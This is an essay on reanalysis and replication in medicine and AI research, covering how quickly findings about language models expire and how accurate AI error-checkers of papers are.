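Medical researchers have counted reanalyses of clinical trials, but no comparable count exists for AI. For *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues searched a database covering several decades of biomedical publications and found only 37 reanalyses that used the original patient data to test the original hypothesis. Thirteen (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original trial about which patients should be treated. Nine of these recommended treating more patients, one recommended treating fewer, and three recommended treating different patients.

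According to *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers* (Conger, 2014), only five of the 37 clinical trial reanalyses came from entirely independent teams. The other 32 shared at least one author with the original trial.

The 35% doesn't mean that a third of trials are wrong. John Ioannidis, the study's senior author, told Conger that the figure may be partly an artefact, because a reanalysis that reaches exactly the original result is hard to publish. Many of the reanalyses also changed the method, with 18 of the 37 differing from the original mainly in their statistical approach and 12 in how they defined or measured the outcome. One trial had found that injecting chemicals into enlarged veins in the oesophagus reduced deaths but didn't prevent further bleeding. A reanalysis with a different statistical model found the reverse.

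Results differ when researchers choose trials before knowing how the reanalysis will turn out. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, looked at 37 trials from two journals that require data sharing. They obtained data for 17 and fully reproduced 14. Of the other three, two had errors that didn't change the conclusion, and the third described its methods too vaguely to check.

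Siebert and colleagues drew 62 trials at random from the main studies behind European drug approvals. They received data for only 10, after a median wait of 253 days, and reproduced the conclusions of all 10. If reanalysis changed the conclusions of 35% of trials, ten in a row without a change would happen only about 1% of the time. But companies may be more willing to share data from trials they expect to hold up, so the result is weak evidence about the other 52.

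The same selection affects what we know about errors in AI papers. The Chinchilla refit and the reversal of the advice on repeated data attracted attention because they found errors, and nobody knows how many people refitted a published law, got the same answer and never reported it. To estimate how often AI papers are wrong, someone would have to reanalyze a random sample of claims and report every result, including cases where the team refused to share its data.

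Releasing data doesn't ensure that anyone will reanalyze it. By late 2019, three platforms offered data from about 8,000 clinical trials. Siebert and colleagues found 88 publications based on this data, of which only three were reanalyses. One contradicted the original study, one suggested that the original had overestimated the treatment's effect, and one agreed with the original.

### Findings that expire first

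A correction to an AI result may also arrive after the models it concerns are no longer in use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same setup on all the models and fitted a trend to the size of the effect over time. They called a finding expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by the end of September 2026.

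| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

One of the expired findings comes from a 2023 study in which 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 at the time. Recent models rarely invent references, although some still do.

This is a replication, since Queen and Zou collected new data, but their results don't refute the 2023 study, which may have been entirely right about GPT-3.5. An effect that is missing from newer models could have been real in the old ones or an error from the start. To find out which, someone has to test the old model or reanalyse its saved outputs. Once a company withdraws a model, the saved outputs may be all that is left, which is a good reason to publish them.

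If an outsider discovered today that the 2023 team had miscounted and that the true share of fake references was 45%, the correction would improve the historical record but hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The Chinchilla refit took two years and the refit of the law for repeated data took about three, but Queen and Zou report that most of the findings they tested had disappeared or greatly weakened within 15 months of publication.

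Those two refits still mattered because they corrected methods and formulas that researchers were still using. Corrections to a benchmark's answer key or grading software also matter as long as developers keep reporting scores on it. Most of the expired findings concerned things that models couldn't do, such as counting letters or finding facts in the middle of a long text. Structural limits and social biases more often weakened without disappearing. The findings that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement. One of these, the tendency of models to favour their own answers when they act as judges, grew stronger.

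Journals add to the delay. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes an April 2026 study in PLOS One that concluded that doctoral students consistently beat generative AI on certain exam questions. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (Axios, 2026) cites a study on the ethics of AI therapy that used GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

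Turner advises publishing a preprint before peer review, or perhaps skipping peer review if the results won't stay relevant long enough. Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, want critiques to have the authority of a major conference. Critics can get some of the speed and some of the authority by posting a preprint with code immediately and submitting the paper for review afterwards. The preprint reaches readers while the claim still matters, and the reviewed version gives the original team less reason to dismiss the critique.

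### Using AI to search papers for errors

AI can speed up the search for errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR. The checker looks for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculated table or a claim that contradicts the reported results. One copy of the model lists possible mistakes, and another rechecks them and removes false alarms.

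The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, more than half of them in mathematics. For NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because the number also increased when the researchers checked only the first ten pages. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had at least one flag for a mistake that might affect the results or mislead a reader.

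The researchers checked all 316 of the checker's flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them, which is its recall. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the average paper has about 3.9 mistakes that the checker finds and another 2.6 that it misses. This is a rough estimate, because the 60 papers all had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

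At that precision, nearly 2,000 of the roughly 11,700 flags in the full collection would be wrong. Someone has to check each flag before contacting a paper's authors, so human time is still the main resource required.

The false alarm rate also depends on the model and how researchers use it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three open-weight models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether they contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in over 90% of articles in six of the journals. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal, so they probably reveal little about the articles. Even Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged something in 99.2% of papers. A model's report that a paper contains an error is therefore almost useless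 by itself, and an outsider needs a claim about a specific line that a person can verify.

Newer systems raise fewer false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewers. Most had a false-positive rate below 10% on clean copies of the papers, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. The paper's own system, SKEPTHICAL, retrieves cited papers, checks mathematics with computer algebra and runs code to test numerical claims. On the machine learning papers, however, it was no better at finding citation errors than the best single language model.

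In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Google researchers used real errors instead of planted ones. Their test set was 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. They report that a single call to a language model, without their more elaborate tool, would have caught more than half of the errors before the papers were submitted. This figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how many sound papers the same call would wrongly flag.

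An outside checker could have spotted the implausibly narrow confidence interval in the Chinchilla paper but could not have found its cause, which was in code that only DeepMind had.
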